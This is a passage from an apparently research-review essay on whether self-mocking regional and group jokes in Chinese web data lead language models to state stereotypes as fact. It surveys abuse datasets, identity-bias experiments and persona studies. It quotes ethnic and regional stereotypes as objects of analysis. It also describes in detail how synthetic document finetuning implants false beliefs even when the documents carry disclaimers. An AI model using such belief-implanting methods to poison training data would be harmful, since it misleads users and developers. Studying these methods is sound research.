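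The other example is closer to in-group mockery. The writer declares opposition to racism, then expresses disgust at black people, then laughs at *guoren*, a word for one's compatriots, for their double standards. The word suggests that the writer is Chinese. In the first half, the writer is probably echoing a hypocrisy, in Sperber and Wilson's sense, to ridicule it. Deng and colleagues give it as an example of an attack on a group. They may be right, but the label doesn't show whether the group is black people or the Chinese, or whether the writer belongs to it.

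Deng and colleagues removed other clues when they prepared the data. They kept individual comments without their threads and deleted usernames and emojis, which would have included the smirking dog at the end of the manhole joke. Their annotators still agreed well on whether a comment was offensive, with a score of 0.82, far above any in the study of reclaimed slurs. The two studies used different measures and texts, and the COLD annotators also had an easier task because they weren't asked to imagine who had written a comment.

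A classifier trained on COLD labelled 81% of the test comments correctly, but only 38% of the anti-bias ones. Many anti-bias comments describe a prejudice and then reject it, and the classifier seemed to react to the description, confusing mentioning an insult with using one. Ironic comments are probably harder to classify, because their writers don't openly reject the prejudice.

SWSR is a little more useful for testing the hypothesis, because it records each commenter's self-reported gender and location. A researcher could search women's comments for mockery of women. This would take extra work, because the labels only show whether a sexist comment targets an individual or a group, and some targets are men. Jiang and colleagues found that men and women were about equally likely to post sexist comments. They suggest that many of the women were attacking men who had made hostile remarks,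 which would not be self-mockery.

One comment in SWSR does seem to be a feminist's joke about feminists. The user lists several insulting names for feminists and adds that they are "all me". Annotators labelled the comment as not sexist, but the classifiers misclassified it as sexist. Jiang and colleagues attribute the error to the many sexist words in the comment. A reader can easily tell that the user has adopted the insults, perhaps to mock the people who use them.

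In a trial round, Jiang and colleagues also traced most disagreements about sexism to missing context. One annotator saw nothing sexist in a comment about people with brains so smooth that you could skate on them. The annotators then read the original post, which showed that the comment was an insult to women.

*NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists about thirty Chinese datasets on abuse and sarcasm, but describes none of them as separating a group member's self-mockery from an outsider's attack. A footnote mentions self-mockery as an example of sarcasm that isn't toxic and so falls outside the review's subject. That boundary is sensible for removing abuse, but it excludes the self-mockery that a model might repeat as fact.

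Their list does include sets built to study irony and sarcasm. In one of them, 2.71% of 91,782 Weibo items are ironic, while other sets were built to be half sarcastic. The Weibo figure would depend on how the researchers chose the items, so it may not show how common irony is on Weibo. It also covers every kind of irony, from remarks about the weather to remarks about the nation.

Ren and colleagues also rank 13 Chinese platforms by how toxic their comments are, with Tieba first and Zhihu twelfth. They based the ranking on the nature of the platforms, governance reports and well-known cases, so it is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. If it is roughly right, the amount of Tieba text in a corpus could noticeably affect what a model learns. The audit and *ChineseWebText 2.0* don't break their figures down by website. *ChineseWebText 2.0* labels about a fifth of its texts as dialogue,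 which may include forum threads, but the label doesn't identify the website.

### Jokes that come with a label

Some Chinese training data consists entirely of jokes. *CFunModel* (Yu, Hu and Wan, 2025) introduces CFunSet, a collection of more than 160,000 examples for teaching a model about humour. Much of it comes from older collections, including scripts of crosstalk, a traditional form of comic dialogue. The researchers added over 20,000 jokes from JokeBar, a joke forum on Tieba.

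CFunSet includes 20,000 jokes taken from posts and comments of more than 50 characters. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, selected the texts that contained a single joke and nothing else. Each joke then became an exercise in which a model receives the first sentence and has to produce the whole joke. CFunSet doesn't label which group a joke mocks or whether its author belongs to that group, so the labels can't show how many of the 20,000 are jokes by people from Henan about Henan.

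CFunSet shows that researchers can easily collect thousands of jokes from Tieba. It doesn't show that these jokes are in any pretraining corpus, because Yu and colleagues collected them for a later stage of training. In CFunSet, the jokes also come with an instruction to write a joke, whereas a joke in a web crawl has only the context that remains after cleaning. The same caveats apply to Ruozhiba, another Tieba forum, whose absurd questions developers have deliberately used as training data.

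### The number nobody has supplied

None of these studies measures what share of a pretraining corpus is ironic in-group mockery. There is probably some, because such jokes are common on the Chinese web and crawlers copy much of the web, but any claim that there is a lot or hardly any would be a guess.

The balance between mocking and sincere replies to questions like the child's matters more than the share of jokes in the whole collection. Suppose that one text in a million contained a joke by a Chinese author about Chinese people. A collection the size of ChineseWebText 2.0, with 1.8 billion texts, would then contain about 1,800 such texts. They could matter a great deal if only a few thousand texts discussed whether Chinese people are clever.

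To measure the share properly, researchers would have to sample pages at random instead of searching for slurs. They would also need to keep the threads and any information in the posters' profiles, and ask members of each group how they read the posts. The disagreements in the slur study suggest that the result would be a range rather than a single figure.

Work on English forums leaves a similar gap. *ChineseWebText 2.0* lists about 1.5 million texts from banned Reddit communities, an even more selective source than a keyword search. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) describes RedditBias, a collection for testing chat models for bias about religion, race, gender and sexuality. The paper also cites a 2018 experiment in which models trained on Twitter conversations were about as biased as the conversations. This supports the idea that a slant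 in the training text carries over to the model, which is the third link in the chain. But the experimenters used automatic detectors of bias and offensive language, which would probably have treated a joke and a sincere insult alike.

Reddit is useful for studying in-group mockery because its users sort themselves into named communities, many of them for a single country, city or profession. A researcher could compare how people talk about a place in its own forum with how they talk about it elsewhere. The same comparison would work on Tieba, which has forums for provinces and cities.

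## How training can turn a joke into a claim

If a crawler copies the reply about the manhole cover into a training corpus, pretraining trains the model to predict "we Henan people can't be trusted" because those are the tokens that come next, whether or not the author meant them. The third link in the chain depends on how the model uses the sentence when someone asks a plain question about people from Henan.

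### Averaging over possible authors

According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model learns to mimic the author of whatever text it receives. The article's writer gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 143 words of a colleague's recent work. The model named the colleague, although it was released before the piece and couldn't have been trained on it. Identifying the author helps a model predict the text, just as solving a detective story helps a reader guess the murderer's name.

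A bare question reveals much less about who will answer it. "Can you trust people from Henan?" could come from a joking thread or from an earnest advice column. The best prediction then averages over the kinds of source in which the question might appear:

$$P(c \mid q) = \sum_s P(s \mid q)\, P(c \mid q, s)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ is the claim and $s$ is a kind of source. $P(s \mid q)$ is the weight of that source given the question, and $P(c \mid q, s)$ is how often answers from that source contain the claim.

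In an invented example with two kinds of source, joking threads have a weight of 0.6, and half of their answers contain the claim that Henan people can't be trusted. Sincere text has a weight of 0.4, and 5% of its answers contain the claim. The probability of the claim is then

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.32$$

If the weight of joking threads drops to 0.2, sincere text has a weight of 0.8, and the probability becomes

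$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.14$$

The claim is now less than half as likely, but jokes still account for most of the probability that remains.

Joking threads can have a weight of 0.6 even when they are a small part of the corpus. Suppose they are only 1% of the pages, but this question appears 150 times as often per page in them as it does elsewhere. Their weight is then $1.5 / (1.5 + 0.99)$, or about 0.6. If the question appears only 25 times as often, their weight is about 0.2. The wording of a question could therefore matter a great deal, because some phrasings are common in jokes and rare elsewhere.

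The formula is a simplification, because a neural network doesn't keep a list of sources. The weights in the formula also change as an answer gets longer. An answer that opens with "Henan is a province in central China" doesn't resemble a joking thread, so a confession about manhole covers is less likely to follow. Post-training makes chat models more likely to open this way.

For a model to state a joke calmly as fact, training has to separate the claim from its joking tone. Averaging alone would usually preserve that tone, which would give the reader some warning. Experiments with false documents show that training can make a model rely on a claim well beyond the documents that contained it.

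### Implanting a false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply a model comes to believe a false claim that researchers deliberately teach it. They count a claim as deeply believed if the model uses it in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

The researchers' most successful method was synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. They started with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. A language model then listed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and wrote and revised thousands of these documents. The researchers mixed 40,000 of them, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then trained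 Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model, to predict the next token of this mixture, usually with one false claim at a time.

The researchers tested 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. A second grade concerned earlier events, such as a golfer refusing to join a new league. "Subtle" claims were technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. "Egregious" claims contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law rather than an inverse square law.

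The researchers tested how far a claim spread by setting tasks that never mentioned it. For the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), they asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one.

The researchers also tested whether the trained model would keep to the claim when challenged. They told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. In most cases the trained model kept to the claim, often defending it with details from the invented world. The egregious claims were less stable. The model trained on a false law of gravity used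 that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

Two other methods worked less well. A persuasive instruction in the prompt made the model use the claim in ordinary tasks, but the model often dropped it when challenged. Editing the parameters directly, with a method designed to replace single facts, mostly failed to produce a consistent belief.

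The internal evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers caution that a detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief, since a probe might pick up a quirk of the synthetic documents.

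A false claim took hold more easily if the model already gave it a higher probability before training. That probability predicted success fairly well, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. This is worrying for stereotypes, because a familiar one has probably appeared many times in a model's training data before the model is trained on any particular joke.

Slocum and colleagues also varied who made the claim in the documents. The model learned it about equally well whether the documents attributed it to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the model's belief slightly on some tests. Because the documents all agreed with one another, the experiment doesn't show what happens when good sources contradict bad ones. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models can learn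 to favour sources that look reliable.

### Documents that admit they are false

In an appendix, the team tested whether the model would still learn a claim from documents that were labelled as false. They put a one-line notice at the top of every document saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also summarised the invented world and listed which parts were untrue.

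Both notices weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A third notice, "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan", worked no better. When the researchers asked the model directly whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised the disclaimer and identified the documents as false. Either it didn't use this ability during training, or the ability didn't stop it from learning the content.

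Changing the format to conversations didn't help by itself. The team trained models on synthetic chats in which an assistant repeated the false claim, and either the user's message or the assistant's reply included a notice that the claim was false. Again, the notice affected only the egregious claims.

An instruction to pretend had a much stronger effect. The training chats began with a description of the false facts, labelled as false, and the instruction "you must pretend as if these facts are true". The assistant then replied as if they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model's answers no longer fitted the false claims, however plausible those claims were.

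The same idea worked less well in documents. Putting an instruction to pretend at the top of each document prevented belief in the egregious claims and substantially lowered scores on a test that made the model choose between full descriptions of the true and false worlds. Only the chat version stopped the belief from forming in all cases.

Slocum and colleagues think it likely that the instruction activated a role, and that training then changed "a roleplay-like portion of the model's cognition" without changing its normal truthful behaviour. The experiment measured answers, so it doesn't show that such a portion exists.

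A simpler explanation is also possible. In a separate test, the team told an untrained model to pretend, and it answered simple questions as if the false claim were true. During training with that instruction, the model could therefore predict much of each reply from the prompt. With less error to correct, training would have had less effect on the model's answers without the prompt. A notice that a document is false doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't tell the model to write as if the document were true.

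Both explanations suggest that a joke should teach the model little about the group in general if the surrounding text already makes the joke predictable. But if data cleaning has removed the landlord's advertisement and the rest of the thread, the model has to get better at predicting "Henan people can't be trusted" without them, and the claim is more likely to spread to other contexts.

### How far the comparison holds

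Irony differs from the disclaimers in these experiments, which contradicted documents that otherwise argued for their claims in a serious tone. An ironic comment has no such label, but its exaggeration or absurdity can show that it isn't meant literally, as with the plan to come back for the lamp post. It is hard to say which signal is stronger for a model in training. Irony is less explicit and easier to miss, but a model that misses it will also predict the rest of the thread badly, whereas a disclaimer has no effect on how the rest of the document reads.

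Clark and Gerrig treat irony as a kind of pretence, so the pretending chats may be a closer match for self-mockery than the labelled documents. Only the chats gave full protection, but they opened with an explicit instruction to pretend. A crawler collects forum jokes about people from Henan as documents, without any such instruction.

Invented facts also differ from stereotypes. Whether a golfer joined a league has a definite answer, and few other pages discuss it. "Henan people are dishonest" is vague, and the corpus already contains many examples of people repeating, rejecting and joking about it. Post-training teaches chat models to avoid insulting groups, but not to avoid errors about baking temperatures. Slocum and colleagues list as a limitation that they studied isolated facts rather than larger systems of belief or value judgments.

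The amounts of text aren't comparable either. False beliefs usually appeared after about 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but these documents consistently supported one claim, and the model was trained on them in a short burst after its main training. Jokes in a pretraining corpus are scattered among billions of other texts, some of which contradict them. The experiments show that a model can come to believe a claim that is clearly marked as false, but they don't establish how many jokes it would take.

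### Whose thought the sentence expresses

Self-mockery is usually in the first person, and irony often attributes a thought to somebody else. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested both features with beliefs about the self. They trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set contained about 343 replies that expressed one of six beliefs, such as "I am incapable" or "I am lovable", but almost never named it.

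The researchers then presented other situations, each with six possible replies, and recorded which reply the model assigned the highest probability. They tested kinds of response that the training had not covered, such as how a person explains an event or copes with it. Before training, the reply matching a given belief ranked first 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. After training on that belief, the share rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

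The effect also reached factual questions, although the training contained none. Models trained to sound incapable replied "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as those trained to sound capable, even on questions where both kinds of model knew the answer. When the researchers replaced the original setting, a talk with a counsellor, with an ordinary assistant's instructions or no instructions, the belief shift shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size.

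Wu and colleagues tested the effect of attribution by presenting the same sentences in several ways to three of the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the reported thoughts of a man called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The other two models showed the same order. In all three, at least three quarters of the effect remained when the sentences were attributed to Sam, and at least half remained when they were on the worksheet.

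Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed most in their judgments about Sam, but they changed by similar amounts in their judgments about themselves and about Jordan, a person who never appeared in the training. So a model that learns from a forum that somebody thinks badly of Henan people may also adopt that opinion to some degree.

The comparison is still loose because an ironic speaker dismisses the thought they attribute to someone, while "Sam thought" only attributes it. The sentences were also sincere, and the beliefs were about individuals. Wu and colleagues note that their formats differed in more than whose thoughts they presented, so they don't explain the difference by grammatical person alone.

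### Descriptions of a population

Of these experiments, the one closest to a group stereotype concerns people who use AI assistants. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) wrote four sets of documents about the same tasks, changing only the motive attributed to most users. In one group of matched forum threads, a brand strategist asks an assistant to analyse competitors. The strategist wants to help a cooperative of artisans in the prosocial version, and to manipulate a competitor's clients into breaking their contracts in the antisocial version. The remaining versions attribute the request to legitimate ambition or to a wish to finish the task.

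Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model on more than 12,000 documents from each set. They then asked each copy what usually motivates users and what share of users has each motive. Each copy's estimates moved towards the motive in its training documents. The estimates still differed between copies after the researchers warned each copy that its recent training had been false and told it to answer from common sense.

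The generalisation also affected how the models judged individual requests. Copies trained on the antisocial documents attributed a bad intention to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. The antisocial copies also reported less trust in people in general. To check whether gloomy text alone could cause this, the researchers trained other copies on accounts of misfortunes that were nobody's fault. These copies did not develop the same beliefs about users, so the claims about people mattered as well as the negative tone.

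When antisocial documents made up 1% of the tokens in the additional training, the model chose the antisocial description 64.4% of the time, averaged over three question formats, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. However, that 1% is a share of a short finetuning run, and 1% of a pretraining corpus would be far more text.

This is good evidence that repeated descriptions can change what a model presents as true of a whole group, but it doesn't test the hypothesis about jokes directly. The documents were written as sincere descriptions and consistently made the same generalisation. They included imitation forum threads in which some users raised doubts, but none in which people made fun of themselves. "AI users" is also a much less familiar group than a nation or a province, so a model may have fewer existing associations to overcome.

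### Jokes on request

Asking a model for a joke is another way to see what it learned in training. Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, took 10,000 joke openings from a large Reddit collection and had six open models finish them. They chose openings without stereotypes from jokes whose original punchlines contained them. In one example, a model finished an Irish joke with a pun on "bar" as a standard and as a place to drink.

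The researchers then repeated the test with two models and told them to complete the joke without being offensive. Classifiers labelled 60.92% of OLMo-2-13B's jokes as stereotyped under the ordinary instruction and 51.64% under the new one. For a Mistral model with 8 billion parameters, the share fell from 60.86% to 43.91%. Toxicity barely changed in either model. Dogra and colleagues conclude that stereotypes are partly built into what the models have learned about humour, and don't appear only when a model is writing edgy jokes.

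That conclusion is plausible, but the test makes the result look more dramatic than it is. The openings came from stereotyped jokes, so few other punchlines may have worked. The phrase "without being offensive" also doesn't rule out stereotypes, and many people would find the pun about the Irishman harmless. A request to avoid stereotypes would have been a more direct test.

The team also measured how unlikely each punchline was under the model by averaging the negative log-probability of its tokens, which is the per-token loss used in pretraining. This average fell from 2.83 for punchlines without stereotypes to 2.76 for strongly stereotyped ones in the OLMo models, but rose from 2.65 to 2.75 in the other three models. The differences are small and do not generally support the idea that a stereotype is the most predictable way to end a joke.

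People's ratings could strengthen the habit during post-training. In a set of satirical headlines by GPT-4, stereotypes appeared in 20.51% of the headlines people found funny and 9.09% of the rest. These percentages match 8 of 39 headlines and 5 of 55, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern is real, rewarding a model for being entertaining might also reward it for stereotyping.

The study shows that stereotyped jokes remain easy to get from models that follow instructions. Because the models were asked for jokes, it doesn't show that they would offer a punchline as the answer to a sincere question.

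### Keeping the voices apart

A competing prediction is that a capable model may learn who speaks ironically and use irony only where it fits. In the mixture formula, a sincere question to an assistant would then give joking threads a weight close to zero, and the probability of the claim would fall to about 0.05, its rate in sincere text. More jokes in the corpus might even help, because the model would have more examples from which to learn the difference between joking and sincere text.

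Pretraining makes this plausible, since a model that can recognise a journalist from 143 words should also be able to recognise a forum where everyone jokes about manhole covers. Understanding AI describes post-training as then teaching the model to play one character nearly all the time, usually a friendly and mild-mannered one. That character has little in common with a sarcastic forum user.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide some direct support in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had models play characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus, such as Aristotle, who thought the Sun orbits the Earth. Instructions, examples in the prompt and ordinary finetuning on the role changed what the models said, but hardly changed the internal signs of what they represented as true. Some other kinds of training had deeper effects. The largest shift came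 from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. A method for training a model's character produced a smaller shift.

Together with the pretending chats, this suggests that a model can say false things in a role without relying on them elsewhere. In most of these cases, though, the researchers made the role clear. The labelled documents are the main evidence against this, because the model learned the falsehood even though it could recognise it when asked. More capable models may have the same problem. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models learned implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, although their documents contained no warnings or irony.

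The two predictions differ most clearly on the effect of context. Researchers could finetune copies of one model on the same self-mocking jokes, some with the full threads and others with only the jokes themselves, and then ask each copy plain questions about the group. If the model distinguishes between the voices in a thread, the copy trained on full threads should answer much as it did before finetuning. If that copy also starts to repeat the jokes as facts, recognisable irony does little to prevent the error.

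## What changes when the user says they belong to the group

The question "Why are we Henan people so dishonest?" uses wording that is common in joking threads and rare in reference books. That wording should give the jokes more influence on the answer, according to the mixture formula for how training can turn a joke into a claim. But a user who first writes "I'm from Henan" may get a kinder answer, because developers train chat models not to insult the people they talk to. The fourth link in the chain, the cue, depends on which effect is stronger.

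The largest experiments on group membership don't involve a user at all. They test what models write after the word "we".

### Sentences that begin with "We are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models write sentences beginning with "We are" and "They are". Base models continued the words. Chat models tend to ask what the user wants, so the researchers gave most of them a random sentence from a web corpus as context and told them to write a new sentence with the required opening. After discarding very short and repetitive sentences, the researchers kept 1,000 per opening for each model. A classifier then labelled every sentence positive, neutral or negative.

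For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a positive label depend on the opening:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{positive})}{1 - P(\text{positive})} = \alpha + \beta_1 w + \beta_2 v + \beta_3 n$$

Here $w$ is 1 for a "we" sentence and 0 for a "they" sentence, $v$ measures how varied the words are, and $n$ is the sentence's length. The odds ratio, $e^{\beta_1}$, is the odds that a "we" sentence is positive divided by the odds for a "they" sentence of the same length and variety, so 1 means no difference. A second regression gives the odds ratio for a "they" sentence being negative. Hu and colleagues call the first measure in-group solidarity and the second out-group hostility.

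Across the models that could complete the bare openings, the odds ratio was 1.93 for solidarity and 2.15 for hostility. The paper describes the first result as "we" sentences being 93% more likely to be positive, but the 93% refers to odds. If 30% of a model's "they" sentences were positive, an odds ratio of 1.93 would mean about 45% of its "we" sentences were. Only four of the 56 models in this test showed no solidarity, and six showed no hostility. Chat models generally had smaller gaps than base models.

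The researchers also collected sentences with the same openings from four web corpora that developers use for pretraining. These human-written sentences gave odds ratios of 1.68 and 1.70, so in English web text "we" usually introduces something nicer than "they" does. This is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which "we" mostly introduces complaints and models learn to complain after it.

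Part of the reason may be who writes "We are" on the web. One model continued those words with "a group of talented young people" on their way up, which could come from the website of a company or a dance school. Organizations have good reason to praise themselves on their websites, and such pages probably outnumber forum jokes. But when Hu and colleagues controlled for the topic of each sentence, the results hardly changed.

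A further experiment shows how easily new text can change how a model completes these openings. The researchers finetuned three families of older models, GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ, on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. The odds ratio for solidarity rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and for hostility from 1.83 to 6.50. After training on Republican tweets, a small GPT-2 model wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." When the researchers first removed every positive "we" sentence and every negative "they" sentence from the tweets, the gaps after training were about as large as in the original model, or smaller.

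So a model picks up the attitude its training text attaches to "we". Partisans use the word with pride. Training on tweets by people who use "we" to put themselves down might well have the opposite effect, but Hu and colleagues didn't train on a collection of such tweets.

They also looked at two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. In the models' replies, the odds ratios were 1.80 for solidarity and 1.57 for hostility. In the users' sentences, they were 1.86 and 2.58, so the users were at least as partial as the models.

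### The same test in Chinese

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, adapted the method to ten Chinese models, five base and five chat. They used four openings with "we" ("we are", "we typically", "we often" and "we believe") and the same four with each of the two written Chinese forms of "they", the default form and the form for women only. Each model produced 2,000 sentences per opening, for a total of 240,000.

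They then added 57,600 sentences about 240 social groups, for a total of 297,600. The main text gives 20 added sentences for each combination of group and opening, but the appendix gives 50, which would make 144,000 added sentences.

In general, the models again wrote more favourably about "we" than about "they". The paper's 2025 version reports odds ratios above 1 on both measures for all ten models, and about 1.4 for two chat models, Hunyuan-Standard and DeepSeek-V3. Base models leaned more towards hostile "they" sentences than towards warm "we" sentences. In the version published in 2026, many of the odds ratios lie between 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.2, a model with 30% positive "they" sentences would have 34% positive "we" sentences, a difference too small for any single reader to notice.

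After one "we" opening, the base model GLM-4-9B wrote of "the new youth of the Chinese nation", who must study hard and contribute to the prosperity of the motherland, much as a school essay or a slogan would. In Chinese, an unprompted "we are" can therefore elicit the same official pride that people echo when they comment "Amazing, my country" under bad news.

In a "they" sentence, Qwen3-8B-Base wrote "They are often seen as 'thieves' or 'swindlers.'" This reports a prejudice without endorsing it, but a sentiment classifier would probably label the sentence negative in either case. Classifiers have the same problem with "we" sentences, because sarcastic praise looks positive and affectionate mockery looks negative.

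The setup may also have steered chat models away from forum talk. Like Hu and colleagues, the team gave the models a context sentence, in this case from ChineseWebText, using only sentences with a quality score of at least 0.9. Such sentences tend to be polished prose, which a model is less likely to continue in the style of a Tieba thread.

The chat model Qwen3-8B also produced so many short or repetitive sentences that only 15% of its "we" sentences passed the filter. For the other chat models, between 70% and 90% passed, so the general pattern doesn't depend on Qwen3-8B. Its results, including unusually strong negativity towards the feminine "they", deserve less weight.

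#### Named groups

The test of 240 groups is more directly relevant to jokes about Henan because it elicits statements about particular kinds of people, using the openings "As X, we are" and "As X, they are". The groups include 29 regional ones, such as Northeasterners and Shanghainese, as well as 45 nationalities and 11 ethnic groups.

In "As Shanghainese, they are", "they" most naturally refers to the Shanghainese, though Liu and colleagues treat it as referring to outsiders. On the natural reading, the "we" and "they" openings compare how a model describes the same people in the first and third person, which suits our purposes better than the comparison the researchers intended. If "we" led a model to imitate the way a group mocks itself, the first-person sentences should be more negative than the third-person ones.

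The model described most kinds of group at least as favourably in the first person. The odds ratios are mostly above 1, although not always significantly. These sentiment results come from a single base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and don't show what a chat model would tell a user.

Ethnicity and education are exceptions, with odds ratios near or below 1. The paper's discussion lists level of education, along with gender and nationality, as a category with especially strong favouritism towards "we", but the published chart doesn't support this for education. The chart should count for more because it shows the measured results.

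For ethnicity, Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model more careful about sensitive groups. That doesn't fit well, because Qwen3-8B-Base is a base model, and they list it as one themselves. Another possibility is that a lot of Chinese writing about ethnic minorities, such as tourist material, praises them in the third person. Neither explanation involves minorities mocking themselves, and the sentiment scores can't be used to tell which is right.

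The published paper, *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026), also scores the sentences for toxicity. Post-training often narrowed the sentiment gap between "we" and "they", but the toxicity gap was more persistent. For sexual orientation, toxicity was instead higher towards the in-group. This result fits the hypothesis best. Gay and bisexual people have reclaimed several insults, and a model trained on their conversations might use those words after "As homosexuals, we". But the category has only eight groups, and a toxicity score can't distinguish a reclaimed slur from an expression of self-hatred or a bigot's parody.

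#### Chinese conversations with ChatGPT

In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues searched WildChat, a collection of conversations that Hu and colleagues had also used, for Chinese sentences containing phrases such as "we are" and "they often". Of the 4,079 sentences they found, ChatGPT had written 3,586 and users 493. ChatGPT's sentences tended to favor "we" and to be negative about "they", with odds ratios around 2 for both. Users' sentences showed no significant preference for "we" and only a weak tendency to be negative about "they".

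The data don't establish the team's conclusion that the bias grows stronger in real conversation. WildChat contains only ChatGPT models, mostly GPT-3.5, while the controlled test used Chinese models, so the difference could come from the models. There were also so few sentences from users that the test could have missed a real preference. A chatbot also writes "we" for many reasons, such as drafting a company's advertisement or a speech for somebody's boss.

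### Speaking as a group and answering one of its members

In all these sentences, the model speaks as the group or about it. When a person from Henan asks a chatbot whether Henan people are honest, the model has to speak to a member of the group, normally as an outsider. A model that completes "We Henan people are" with a joke about manhole covers could still answer this question sensibly, and one that completes it with praise might still tell the user something insulting about Henan people.

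Telling a model to play a member of a group doesn't necessarily make it answer as members do either. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compares models' answers under an assigned identity with answers from members of the group and from outsiders imitating them. On questions where identity mattered to the answer, the answers of four models playing a white person resembled the outsiders' significantly more than the members' in 23 of 24 comparisons. The count was 18 of 24 for a person with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for a non-binary person.

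The paper's explanation is that people rarely name their own identity when they speak, so text containing "the Asian person" is usually about Asian people and often written by people who aren't. If the same is true when users state their identity, "I'm from Henan" may lead the model to draw more on what outsiders write about Henan than on what Henan people write among themselves. The user could still get the manhole joke, but in its hostile version.

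*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) uses the term "self-sycophancy" for a related behaviour, in which a model playing a political partisan conforms to its own stereotype of partisans and neglects the information in its briefing. Sycophancy usually means telling users what they seem to want to hear. A model that answered a group member's question with a stereotype of the group would be doing something similar to self-sycophancy, but without having been asked to play a role.

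Assigned identities also tend to make models harsher towards the other side. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama 2 individualist or collectivist personas in six languages and had them rate statements from 1 to 9. The personas raised agreement with the matching values a little, but lowered agreement with the opposing values about three times as much. If the personas had made the models more critical of their own side, agreement with the matching values should have fallen.

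Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík (2025), in *BIPOLAR*, used nationality instead. They had five models rate statements about the war between Russia and Ukraine from 0 (negative sentiment) to 100 (positive sentiment). The statements covered 15 kinds of event, each in a positive and a negative form and with either country as the actor. They then repeated the test with the statements in Russian or Ukrainian, and again with English instructions to respond as a Russian or Ukrainian citizen.

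In the two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, citizenship had a much stronger effect than language, and mostly favoured the citizen's own country. One odd exception was that playing a Russian raised the scores for negative statements about Ukraine more than playing a Ukrainian did. Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 shifted less, but usually in the expected direction. All five gave much lower scores to positive statements about Russia when they played a Ukrainian.

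The study helps separate nationality from language, but no user in it states a nationality. It also measures how a model rates news about a war. A Ukrainian who dislikes good news about Russia is taking a side, and we can't infer from that what Ukrainians say about their own manners or honesty.

### Users who name their country in a question about a conflict

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what changes when users say they belong to the group. The researchers wrote imaginary scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, for instance by recruiting children as soldiers. They asked seven open models to classify the act legally, rate its severity, or defend one of the two countries. In most of the study, they swapped the countries' names and compared the answers. In an additional experiment, they changed how the user began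 the prompt. The user claimed to be a law student, a law student from the accused country, or a law student from the victim country.

The experiment covered 16 pairs of countries in conflict or political tension. For each model, the researchers compared 256 pairs of answers to prompts that differed only in whether the student came from the accused country or its victim. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged which answer was kinder to the accused country, without knowing which student had received each answer. Each pair scored 1 if the difference favoured the student's own country, −1 if it disfavoured that country, and 0 if it had no clear direction. The index below is the average of these scores.

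| Model | Towards the user's country | Away from it | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21% | 9% | 0.12 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 33% | 23% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 21% | 15% | 0.06 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 20% | 14% | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 7% | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 26% | 21% | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23% | 20% | 0.03 |

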